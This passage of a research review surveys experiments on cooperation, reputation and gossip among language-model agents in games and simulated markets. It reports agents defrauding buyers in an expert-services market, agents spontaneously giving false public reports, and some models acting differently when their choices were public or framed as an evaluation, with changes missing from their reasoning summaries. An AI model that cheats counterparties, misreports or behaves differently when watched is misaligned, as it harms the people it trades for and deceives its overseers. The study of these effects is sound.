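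In the trust game, the simpler record closed about 73% of the gap between single games and play with fixed partners, compared with about 46% in the prisoner's dilemma. The human experiments showed a similar pattern, which fits the theory of Clark and colleagues. However, the comparison is loose because the human baselines were repeated games among strangers.

### Why more information did not help

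The evidence that the richer record did harm comes mainly from the trust game, where the gap of 1.4 points is well beyond the uncertainty in the averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap of 0.05 is no larger than the uncertainty, and it reversed when Tewolde and colleagues varied the settings. The richer version did slightly better with a two-round record (1.54 against 1.49) and also did better at a δ of 0.9 (1.41 against 1.32). The safer conclusion is that the extra information brought no reliable benefit.

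A three-round history contains three past games per player in the simpler version and seven in the richer one, arranged as a tree of partners and partners' partners. Seven games are easy for a current model to read, but deciding what they imply about the next move is harder.

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning about that decision into 15 kinds of justification. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the reasoning under the reputation rules, more than under any other mechanism. Returning a partner's good or bad treatment came up occasionally with fixed partners and not at all with changing ones.

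The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. A clean record was therefore worth less than no record, which gives an agent little reason to build one. Such a harsh response to any recent defection also leaves little room to excuse an agent that had only punished a cheat. Its next partner may punish it in turn, and defection then spreads much as it does under contagious punishment. The richer record could have prevented this by showing who defected first, but the models don't seem to have used it that way.

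Tewolde suggests that the models lacked a shared norm for interpreting the histories. When partners change, an agent must decide which defections were justified and guess whether the other agents will agree. A contract avoids this problem by stating the consequence of each action. CoopEval tested only raw histories, so a record that came with an agreed rule for interpreting it, or a label computed using such a rule, might work much better.

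In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, the average payoff fell as δ rose, from 1.54 at a δ of 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9. In theory, it should rise with δ, so this result is hard to reconcile with agents weighing the future carefully. With fixed partners, δ made little difference.

Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why a model acted. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) compared what models did when their choices were public with what they wrote about reputation. Several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the reasoning summaries that OpenAI makes available. The 58% figure is therefore suggestive, but the models' treatment of partners with clean records is stronger evidence.

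### Selection for higher payoffs

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned more. They used replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. The six models started with equal shares, and the calculation ran for 1,000 steps.

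A simple case shows why repetition can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose half the agents in the prisoner's dilemma always defect and the other half cooperate until their partner defects. In a single game, cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting, so cooperation dies out. With fixed partners and a δ of 0.8, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Agent | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a constant defector | Average |
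|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Constant defector | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 |

The conditional cooperators earn more and spread. They would do so from any starting share above a quarter.

The results for the six models followed this pattern. Averaged over the four games, the score for single games fell from 7% to 2% as GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, lost its share. With fixed partners, the score rose from 59% to 99%. The average payoff in the trust game rose from 9.31 to 9.99, and cooperation in the public goods game rose from 33% to 99%. With mediators or contracts, the models also ended at or very near full cooperation.

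This is encouraging for direct reciprocity, but Tewolde and colleagues did not run the calculation for reputation. The calculation needs a table of what each model earns against each other model, but when partners change, an agent's earnings depend on the whole mix of agents and their records. So there is no evidence here that selection would rescue a market that relies on records.

The calculation may also make selection look smoother than it is. It treats the population as infinite, so it leaves out luck and the advantage an agent in a small market can gain by making its rivals poorer. The models started with equal shares, which gave the cooperative ones enough cooperative partners. No new models entered, so the calculation didn't test whether an agent built to exploit the survivors could invade.

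### Partners without names

CoopEval's agents always knew something about the partner they faced, but those in *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) began each match knowing nothing about theirs. Five agents running the same small open model played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with ten rounds per match. Each agent saw its partner's earlier moves in the current match. Between matches, it saw the histories of its past matches without names, so it could not tell whether it had met the current partner before.

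This set-up allows direct reciprocity for ten rounds and no reciprocity afterwards. All agents knew the match would end after round ten, so in theory backward induction rules out cooperation.

Jung and colleagues then told two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators", which forgive occasional defections and do not exploit the last rounds, and measured how the other three responded. With models trained to reason at length, cooperation among those three rose by an average of about 9 percentage points (14 for Qwen3-8B, 12 for a small DeepSeek model and only 1 for Olmo-3-7B). With two ordinary instruction-following models, it fell by 12 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 9 for Gemma-3-12B. The resilient cooperators themselves cooperated 4 to 24 points less in the mixed group than in a group of only resilient cooperators.

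When agents are anonymous, good experiences can only change how an agent treats everyone. After good experiences, some models became more trusting and others more exploitative, so a market designer could not count on a few honest agents to improve the rest.

Jung and colleagues tested reputation separately, by having models play single rounds against a stranger with a public score. The score ranged from −5 to +5 and equalled the stranger's recent cooperations minus its defections. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, and instruction-following models 37 points more often. Telling models that their own choice would go on record raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the instruction-following models.

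These small models rewarded a good score, while CoopEval's much stronger models did not reward a good history. A ready-made number may be easier to act on than a list of past games. But the score was a first-order record, so it would also fall for agents that punish cheats. The test had no later rounds, and it shows only how models react to a described reputation, not whether they would maintain one.

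### Other prompts, newer models and longer games

Models almost always defect in CoopEval's single games, partly because they are instructed to maximise their own points. Perrault and Wilder used a more open prompt with newer models, telling them there was no correct answer. Each model chose between packages of paid tasks for itself and another model. Claude Fable 5.1 generally valued the other model's credits as highly as its own, whether or not future partners would see its choices. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 were more generous with credits when their choices were public. Both became less cooperative when they were told the task was an evaluation scored by average credits earned.

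An operator that runs a seller will probably tell it to make money, so CoopEval's instruction is a reasonable test for a market. Small changes in wording still matter. Jung and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones before the change, and 80 points more after it. The reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B.

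CoopEval's six models date from 2024 and 2025. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), from the same group, later tested nine models, several of them newer, in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They again found that all except GPT-4o defected almost every time in a single prisoner's dilemma. They then gave the models a score for how similar their partner's decisions were to their own. Most models switched to cooperation when the score was high enough, but the Gemini and Claude models cooperated even when the prompt said that the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. If models treat ratings in the same way, they could trust a seller because of a displayed number that isn't evidence of anything.

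The games were also short. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Tewolde also worked on, tested seven open models with the same partners for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 10% when it saw the last 80. Replacing most of the 80 rounds with invented mutual cooperation restored much of the lost cooperation, so the old defections reduced cooperation more than the length of the text did. CoopEval's strong result for fixed partners may therefore depend on a record that drops defections after three rounds.

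Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the record and δ, but not the number of traders, so their results cannot show how large a market must be before records matter more than personal experience. Tewolde plans to extend the comparison to agent markets and deceptive opponents. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) already applies mediation and the other mechanisms in a simulated marketplace.

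## Gossip and shared judgements among language-model agents

CoopEval gave its agents lists of past games, and each agent had to decide for itself what a defection meant. Agents in a market can also share their judgements. A cheated buyer can tell others what happened, and they can treat the seller accordingly. Much of the language-model research on this uses the donation game, in which an agent can judge its partner only by reputation.

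### The donation game

In each encounter, one agent is the donor and another the recipient. The donor can give up an amount c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b, or it can refuse, and nothing changes. With c = 1 and b = 5, an agent that gives once and receives once gains 4 overall. In any single encounter, though, the donor is better off refusing.

In the strict version, no two agents meet twice. The recipient can never repay the donor or take revenge, so direct reciprocity is impossible. A donor that cares only about its own total has a reason to give only because future donors may hear what it did. If pairs could meet again, an experimenter could not tell whether agents gave because their partner would remember or because of their reputation with others. The drawback is that the game is short, since nine agents form only 36 pairs and each agent has eight encounters, four as donor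 and four as recipient.

### From an act to a reputation

Future donors need a rule for judging what they hear. The table compares three of the rules that Pires and Santos tested with their artificial agent. Image scoring needs only a first-order record, while the other two also depend on the recipient's reputation.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
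| Helps an agent with a good reputation | good | good | good |
| Refuses an agent with a good reputation | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a known cheat | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a known cheat | bad | good | good |

Image scoring and simple standing differ only in how they score an agent that refuses to give to a known cheat. Suppose A has accepted donations and then refused to give to three honest agents. B, which has always given, now has the chance to donate to A and refuses. Image scoring lowers B's reputation, just as it lowered A's, while simple standing leaves B's reputation unchanged.

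Whether B has any reason to punish A by refusing to donate depends on how other agents judge the refusal. Refusing saves B 1. Under image scoring, B may then lose a donation of 5 at its next turn as recipient, so a self-interested B donates to A despite the cheating. If all donors reason this way, A loses nothing by cheating. Under standing, B saves 1 and keeps its reputation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that eight rules of this kind can keep cooperation stable, and that all of them allow a good donor to refuse a bad recipient.

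### Twelve agents over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes also ran the experiment that later studies build on. Twelve agents running the same model began with 10 units each. A donor could give away any amount, and the recipient received double. Before deciding, the donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents stayed. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

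Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations, those of GPT-4o grew poorer, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern resembles the theoretical models in which a market's starting point determines its outcome.

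The design also penalized generous agents. Only the richer half of the twelve survived, and a donor that gave away 10 units increased a rival's total by 20. This is another instance of the small-population problem, in which an agent's rank depends on how its rivals do.

In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini's agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude's populations did better than without the option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times across all five runs combined. The threat alone may have helped, but with so few runs the improvement could also be luck.

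Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game of fixed length. That objection has limited force here because Vallinder and Hughes never told the agents the number of rounds. A more important limitation is that the system itself supplied the record, whereas agents in a market would often depend on one another's reports.

### Public gossip among self-interested agents

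Zhu and colleagues removed the automatic record, so only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient then wrote a public message in one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical), and every agent could read all earlier messages. They instructed each agent to maximise its own total payoff, discounting later rounds by a factor γ (gamma), which has the same role as δ.

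A donor that gives now and expects to receive next time, then give again, and so on, earns

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

If one refusal excludes an agent from all future help, refusing yields 0. Giving is therefore at least as good when γ ≥ c/b, a threshold of 0.2 when the cost c is 1 and the benefit b is 5. Without gossip, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse, because no future donor learns what happened. Universal refusal is also the only equilibrium with gossip if everyone knows when the game will end. In an endless game with gossip, it is still one of the equilibria.

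The threshold of 0.2 assumes that recipients tell the truth. In the model, a recipient's report has no effect on its own income, so it has no reason either to lie or to be honest.

The proof also has a gap. Donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported for refusing, and recipients report only the act, not the reason for it. This is image scoring, so a donor that meets a known cheat would rather lose 1 by donating than be reported for refusing. Judging by standing, which excuses refusals to known cheats, closes the gap without changing the threshold. Anyone reading a report must then also check the recipient's history, because the cheat is the only witness against the donor.

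In the experiment, nine agents ran the same model, and each pair met once. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% |
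| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Gossip raised the average from about 6% to 86%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model that failed in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, gave almost every time. So a model's failure under one kind of record is weak evidence of how related models will behave under another.

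Telling agents when the game would end also had a clear effect. All games stopped after 36 encounters, but some versions of the instructions called the game endless and others stated its length. Stating the length took DeepSeek's reasoning model from 100% to 0%. However, the standard instructions also advised agents to reason backward when the length was known, so the models did not have to discover that argument themselves.

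The reasoning models from DeepSeek and OpenAI responded to γ much as the theory predicts. At γ = 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek's model gave 0% of the time and o4-mini 1%. At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek's model gave 80% of the time and o4-mini 97%. GPT-4o mini always gave in both cases, so its generosity was not a response to the incentives.

That generosity did not carry over to trade either. Zhu and colleagues set up a market with six sellers and six buyers, where low quality was cheaper to produce and buyers could post reviews. With reviews, GPT-4o mini sellers chose high quality only 13% of the time. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, reviews raised high-quality production from 11% to 99%, and the share of buyers choosing the more expensive customised product from 8% to 95%. Kimi-K2 sellers also reached 99%, but only 38% of Kimi-K2 buyers chose the customised product. These sellers paid to produce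 quality that buyers did not yet trust, and their average earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76.

### False reports and bare signals

Agents sometimes misreported what had happened without being told to lie. In one encounter, Qwen3-235B publicly condemned a donor that had just helped it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised one that had refused. The high averages in the table include such errors.

Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always refused, praised each other and slandered everyone else. These liars did some damage, but with most models the ordinary agents still earned more on average, because they compared the messages with their own experience.

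Letting donors report on themselves did more harm. A donor could claim to have given when it had not, although the recipient could still contradict it. DeepSeek's reasoning model still gave every time and o4-mini 94% of the time. But cooperation fell from 94% to 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% for Kimi-K2 and from 69% to zero for Qwen3-235B. Averaged over all eight models, it fell from 86% to 58%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still works for most models, but a market open to any model would also include the others. Such a market should at least keep sellers' claims about their own conduct separate from buyers' reports.

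Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Average cooperation was 43% when the instructions did not say what the digits meant and 77% when all agents knew that 1 meant approval, not far below the 86% with written messages. Most of the benefit of written messages therefore came from shared meaning rather than richer language. This supports Tewolde's suggestion that CoopEval's agents lacked a common way to interpret the histories they saw.

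### RepuNet: reputations and links

Agents that meet repeatedly can combine gossip with their own experience and avoid partners they distrust. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, studied this with RepuNet, a system of 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. They instructed some agents to be concerned for the group and others to be self-interested.

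After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and a similar note on how others probably see the agent itself. It then decides whether to make or keep a link, which marks the partner as an agent it is willing to meet again. It can also pass gossip to another agent. The listener may cut its link to the agent the gossip is about, but it cannot form a link with an agent it has never met.

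Ren and colleagues used three games:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect, with the same payoffs as in the earlier tit-for-tat example.
- In an energy-saving programme, each agent decides whether to accept some inconvenience that benefits everyone.
- In an investment game, a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds. If the investor agrees, the money doubles, and the trustee can then keep or break its promise.

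The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents kept notes on their partners, whereas it was decisive in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. How the agents were paired explains much of the difference. In a group of 20 that meets repeatedly, an agent can learn about its partners from experience and return to the good ones, but when no pair meets twice, gossip is the only source of information about a partner.

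Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet includes agents instructed to care about the group. Those instructions limit what the experiment can show about self-interested agents, but they were not enough to sustain cooperation by themselves. Cooperation fell to between 9% and 19% in the system that also included such agents but had neither gossip nor reputations.

RepuNet's agents also isolated exploiters. The agents started without links, then those with good reputations formed dense clusters while those with bad reputations lost their connections. Without RepuNet, the network in the investment game fell apart as trustees broke their promises. Ren and colleagues illustrate these patterns with network maps from single runs, which don't show how often they occur. Isolation is a stronger penalty than a low score because it also changes who meets whom, and a cheat with no links has nobody to exploit.

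In the energy-saving game, about 90% of gossip was positive, and the agents that others discussed most had the best reputations. Human gossip tends to follow the opposite pattern, according to research that Ren and colleagues cite. But 85% of the agents were taking part by the end, which left little to complain about, so the 90% figure does not prove that the agents were reluctant to criticise.

Zhu and colleagues' results are more informative here because they separate messages by the donor's action. When a donor refused to give in the donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised the donor, while models without reasoning mostly wrote neutral comments. A careful reader could still take a neutral comment as a warning, but a system that counts only praise and complaints would miss it.

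### Language models as judges

A platform might use one model to judge everyone's conduct. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether a donor was good or bad in 43,200 short scenarios. The scenarios varied in names, wording, kind of help and the recipient's reputation.

Every model except the small Llama 2 7B agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. Most models also approved of helping a bad person, which is wrong under stern judging, but they differed on whether refusing was acceptable. Their verdicts mostly fell between image scoring and simple standing, with newer and larger models tending to be closer to simple standing.

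Pires and colleagues then fed these verdicts into a model of 100 simulated people who play the donation game and tend to imitate those who earn more. Everyone judges by the same language model's rule, and each donation gives the recipient five times what the donor gives up. When everyone shares the same opinion of each person, people help in 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning, which approves only of helping good people. Most of the language models' rules led to help in 50% to 75% of encounters. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern judging, came near the maximum. GPT-4o supported little cooperation even though it was close to standing, because it sometimes excused a refusal to help a good person.

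The ranking changes when people keep their own opinions. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule drops almost to zero, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still supports moderate cooperation.

### How disagreement weakens punishment

Under stern judging, a donor that refuses to help someone it considers bad gains approval from observers who share its opinion and loses approval from those who don't. This is the punishment dilemma again, and Pires and colleagues' formulas show how quickly it can grow. If everyone follows the rule and opinions are independent, with a share g of them favourable, the donor and an observer agree about the recipient with probability g² + (1 − g)². This probability becomes the new share of favourable opinions.

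If 98% of opinions are favourable at first, the share falls to 96% after one round of judging, then to 92%, 86%, 76%, 64% and 54%, and it settles at 50%. Then even someone who never helps anyone has a good reputation with half of all observers, because half of them dislike any given recipient. Cheating no longer damages a reputation, so honest people are refused help as often as cheats. Image scoring avoids this problem because observers need not agree about the recipient, but it still lowers the reputation of anyone who refuses to help a cheat.

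Gossip can restore agreement. In the model, a person who hears gossip adopts someone else's opinion. After an average of one such exchange per person, 37% of the disagreement remains. Under the simplified formula above, about 0.7 exchanges per person between rounds are enough to keep a small disagreement from growing. But if everyone adopts the same false report, they will all exclude the same honest trader.

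Agents could still disagree even if they all used the same model as judge. Two copies of a model can start with different opinions of the recipient, and some models' verdicts changed with the names and the situation. Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were especially sensitive to these changes, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was consistent. A platform could avoid the problem by publishing one verdict per deal instead of letting each agent consult its own copy.

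Instructions can change how a model judges others in unhelpful ways. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four shifted towards image scoring. This shift makes cooperation more robust when opinions are private, but achieves less than standing could when they are shared.

### Judging conduct in groups

Many deals involve more than two agents, such as three that each pay for a shared data set. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which judging rules can sustain cooperation in such groups. In its model, each player can put 1 unit into a pool, which is multiplied by R and split equally among all players, including those who put in nothing.

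Of all 262,144 combinations of a judging rule and a strategy for groups of three, 128 kept cooperation high and stable even when R was only slightly above 1. All 128 follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both of the others have good reputations. If exactly one of the others has a bad reputation, a player with a good reputation does not contribute, and observers approve.

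Suppose R is 2. If all three players contribute, each gains 1. If one free-rides and the others still contribute, the free-rider gains 1.33 and the others 0.33 each. A player therefore gains more by free-riding unless the others stop contributing as soon as they see one bad reputation. If they stopped only when both other members of their group had bad reputations, they would rarely punish a lone free-rider, because in a cooperative population it almost always meets two good players. Groups with two bad members are so rare in such a population that how players respond to them hardly matters.

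The principle makes false accusations harmful. Across the 128 combinations, each percentage point of honest acts that observers wrongly mark as bad lowers average earnings by about two points. The harm would be greater in larger groups, where players are more likely to meet someone with a bad mark. If 5% of agents have bad marks, a player meets at least one of them about 10% of the time in a group of three and about 37% of the time in a group of ten.

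Some of the rules also make recovery difficult. In 12 of the 128 combinations, a population can get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing, because a bad player can regain its reputation only when dealing with good players, or not at all. In the subgroup that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, populations got stuck only when false bad marks were more than about 20 times as common as false good ones. A few undeserved good marks can therefore help a market recover. The analysis assumes an infinite population, so small markets may behave differently.

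Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in groups of three, with 50 runs for each situation. They called contributing and withholding X and Y in the prompts to avoid loaded words. Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding almost regardless of the others' reputations, a pattern close to image scoring. They ran these queries in late 2025, so newer models may judge differently.

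Giving the models background knowledge helped only partly. Wei and colleagues described the features of successful two-player rules in one version of the prompt and explained in another that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding. The models then approved of withholding more often than before when both of the others were bad, but still approved in only a minority of cases when exactly one was bad. In a market with either model as its judge, an agent that refused to subsidise a single known free-rider would usually get a bad mark.

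## A market for expert services with four sellers and four buyers

An agent in the donation game knows whether its partner helped it, but the buyer of an expert service often knows less. Suppose an agent hires another agent to fix a failing program. The seller inspects the program, decides whether it needs a patch or a rewrite, does the work and sends the bill. If the program then runs, the buyer cannot tell whether it paid for a rewrite when a patch would have been enough. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, which means that the buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether it got the right service. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples.

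In an experiment from March 2026, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers in a market for expert services. The researchers varied whether buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before.

### Three ways to cheat

The game comes from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), where students played it. In each round, every buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or large. A basic repair costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a full repair costs 6 and solves both kinds. A repair is worth 10 to the buyer if it solves the problem and nothing otherwise.

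Each seller posts a price for each repair. Buyers compare the prices, then choose a seller or stay out of the market and receive 1.6. The seller finds out how large the problem is, picks a repair and charges either of its two prices. This allows three kinds of fraud:

- Undertreatment is a basic repair for a large problem. It saves the seller 4, and the buyer pays for nothing.
- Overtreatment is a full repair for a small problem, which wastes 4.
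- Overcharging is billing a basic repair at the price of a full one.

Buyers always notice undertreatment, because the problem is still there. They cannot detect overtreatment or overcharging, because a large problem that the seller repaired properly would produce the same result and the same bill.

A seller that cares only about profit always does the basic repair and charges the higher price. A buyer that expects this has a 50% chance of getting its problem solved, which is worth 5 on average, and enters only if 5 minus the price is at least 1.6. The highest whole-number price it will accept is therefore 3. Competition does not push the price lower, because at 2 the seller would earn nothing.

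At a price of 3, a buyer expects to gain 2 and the seller earns 1, so four buyers and their sellers together gain 12 a round. If sellers always chose the right repair, the total would be 24. But the right repair costs 4 on average, so a seller who always chose it would lose money at a price of 3.

### What recognition should change

The researchers ran 15 markets for each combination of rules and instructions. In each market, the same eight agents met for 16 rounds, a number given in their prompts. In some markets, each seller kept a numbered label throughout. In others, the labels had no numbers and the sellers changed places at random, so a buyer could remember how it had been treated but not by which seller. Buyers never learned how a seller had treated other buyers, so recognizing a seller allowed only direct reciprocity.

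Dulleck and colleagues found that the labels can make a difference when buyers can choose their seller, even though everyone knows which round is the last and backward induction seems to rule this out. In the case they describe, sellers charge 5 and solve every problem for the first nine rounds, then charge 3 and undertreat for the last seven. All sellers are equally bad in those last rounds, so a buyer loses nothing by staying with one that treated it well or avoiding one that cheated it.

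This is enough to keep a seller honest in the early rounds. Suppose one seller serves all four buyers, and all four have large problems in round nine. Undertreating them saves the seller 16. In the student version, a seller without buyers receives 1.6 a round, so losing all four costs it 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 in each of the seven remaining rounds, or 16.8 in total. In round ten, the loss would be only 14.4, so cheating would be profitable.

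Recognition could therefore have helped the GPT-5.1 buyers, although nothing guaranteed that it would.

### Lower prices, continued fraud

In single-round markets, sellers posted average prices of 7 or 8 for a full repair, and buyers stayed out of the market. In 16-round markets, sellers lowered their prices and buyers entered. When the researchers told sellers to maximise their own payoff, almost every buyer was trading from round four onwards, but the sellers still planned to undertreat nearly every large problem.

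With these self-interested sellers, the four buyers together earned about 160 over the 16 rounds when sellers were anonymous and only 55 when they were recognisable. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. With the default prompt, which gave sellers no goal, recognition instead raised buyers' income from 103 to 184.

The researchers suggest that buyers respond mainly to prices. Buyers accept a price that looks low enough even from sellers that have cheated them, so sellers lose little by cheating even when buyers can recognise them. This could explain why fraud persisted, but it does not explain such large changes in income. Self-interested sellers undertreated every large problem in both versions, and the average price paid rose only from 3.95 to 4.11.

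The mix of problems explains most of the difference. When a seller always does the basic repair, a buyer with a small problem gains 10 minus the price, and a buyer with a large problem loses the price. The share of small problems can therefore be calculated from the reported incomes and compared with the 50% set by the game's rules.

| Sellers | Buyers' reported income | Implied share of small problems | Buyers' income if half were small |
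|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, anonymous | 160 | 69% | about 79 |
| Self-interested, recognisable | 55 | 48% | about 67 |
| Default, anonymous | 103 | 63% | about 41 |
| Default, recognisable | 184 | 73% | about 71 |

Buyers did not know how large their problem was when they chose a seller, so recognition cannot have changed the mix of problem sizes. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because buyers made about 640 purchases from anonymous self-interested sellers, and 640 independent coin tosses would almost never come up 69% heads. The markets may have shared some of their random draws. If so, significance tests that treat the markets as independent would be misleading. The same calculation works well for the students. It predicts an average income of 1.16 per round with anonymous sellers and 1.09 with recognisable ones, and the actual figures were 1.21 and 0.94.

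With an even mix, buyers facing self-interested sellers would still have earned slightly less when sellers were recognisable, mainly because they paid higher prices and partly because more of them traded when they could have expected to earn more by staying out. Recognisability would still have helped buyers facing default sellers, which repaired 13% of large problems properly when recognisable and almost none when anonymous. But both effects would have been much smaller, and buyers would have earned more by staying out in all four cases.

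### Did buyers ignore the cheating?

Price influenced which sellers made sales. Recognisable self-interested sellers posted an average price of 4.40 for a full repair when they made a sale and 6.63 when they did not.

The evidence that buyers failed to punish cheats is less direct, because the averages don't measure how often a buyer returned to a seller that had just cheated it. Buyers had enough information to identify cheats. A seller that always does the basic repair leaves half its customers with an unsolved problem, so a buyer has a 15 in 16 chance of catching it within four purchases from it. But switching would have achieved little, because the other self-interested sellers cheated too. The useful response was to stop buying until the price fell to 3 or a seller improved. Buyers instead bought in 78% of cases, at an average price of 4.11.

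Under the default prompt, the results faintly suggest that buyers were selective. Recognisable sellers planned to undertreat about 6 percentage points less often than anonymous ones, but the share of large problems actually undertreated was 13 points lower. Buyers may have favoured the less dishonest sellers, or those sellers may have been cheaper.

Students bought less often after being cheated, at least in the versions of the game where the computer assigned them an anonymous seller. Dulleck and colleagues found that they bought in 57% of rounds right after a successful repair and 32% of rounds right after undertreatment.

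### Comparison with students

Of the 936 students in that study, 96 played the two versions closest to the GPT-5.1 markets. In those versions, buyers chose among four sellers and nothing restricted fraud. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for anonymous sellers and the second is for recognisable ones.

| | Students | GPT-5.1, self-interested | GPT-5.1, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 73%, 85% | 67%, 78% | 77%, 88% |
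| Buyers per active seller | 1.5, 1.5 | 3.2, 2.7 | 3.0, 3.1 |
| Large problems undertreated | 73%, 64% | 100%, 100% | almost 100%, 87% |
| Small problems overcharged | 79%, 62% | 99%, 95% | 62%, 100% |
| Average price paid | 5.35, 5.80 | 3.95, 4.11 | 4.66, 4.63 |

About as many GPT-5.1 buyers as students took part, but the GPT-5.1 buyers tended to choose the same seller, usually a cheap one. This makes it hard for a second seller to build a reputation, because a seller with no customers cannot show that it is honest.

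With default sellers, recognition reduced the fraud that buyers could see, but overcharging, which they could not see, became universal.

Students also differed from one another much more than copies of GPT-5.1 did. Even when student sellers were anonymous and were assigned buyers, 27% of them provided the right repair in all 16 rounds. Recognizing sellers is useful in such a mixed market because a cheated buyer may find a better one. In each GPT-5.1 market, all four sellers ran the same model with the same instructions, so a buyer had much less to gain by comparing them. Recognition might be more useful in a market with several models.

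Still, recognition did not significantly improve efficiency among the students either. Price competition may be part of the reason. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) ran a related experiment in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*. They let some student sellers set their own prices and fixed others' prices at 4 and 8 during the first nine rounds. Buyers could recognise sellers in every version.

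When sellers set their own prices, they undertreated 61% of large problems in those nine rounds, compared with 28% when prices were fixed. After their first undertreatment, sellers cut their average price for a full repair from 7.30 to 6.04, and buyers returned to cheats more often than they did under fixed prices. Huck, Lünser and Tyran likewise conclude in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* that human buyers pay too little attention to reputation when sellers compete on price. GPT-5.1's buyers seem to have paid even less attention to it than human buyers do.

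Under fixed prices, undertreatment then jumped to 87% in the last seven rounds, when the price of a full repair dropped to 3. This is close to the pattern Dulleck and colleagues had worked out, in which sellers are honest early and cheat near the end. People can therefore sustain honest service for a while even if they know when the market will close. Nobody has tried fixed prices with the GPT-5.1 agents, but the student results make that a sensible next test.

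Mimra and colleagues also let some buyers see every customer's experience with every seller. Under price competition, undertreatment was 63% with these shared records and 58% with private ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shared records may be more useful to language-model agents than to people, because the agents can easily read long histories, but the GPT-5.1 experiment had only private records.

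### Giving sellers a different goal

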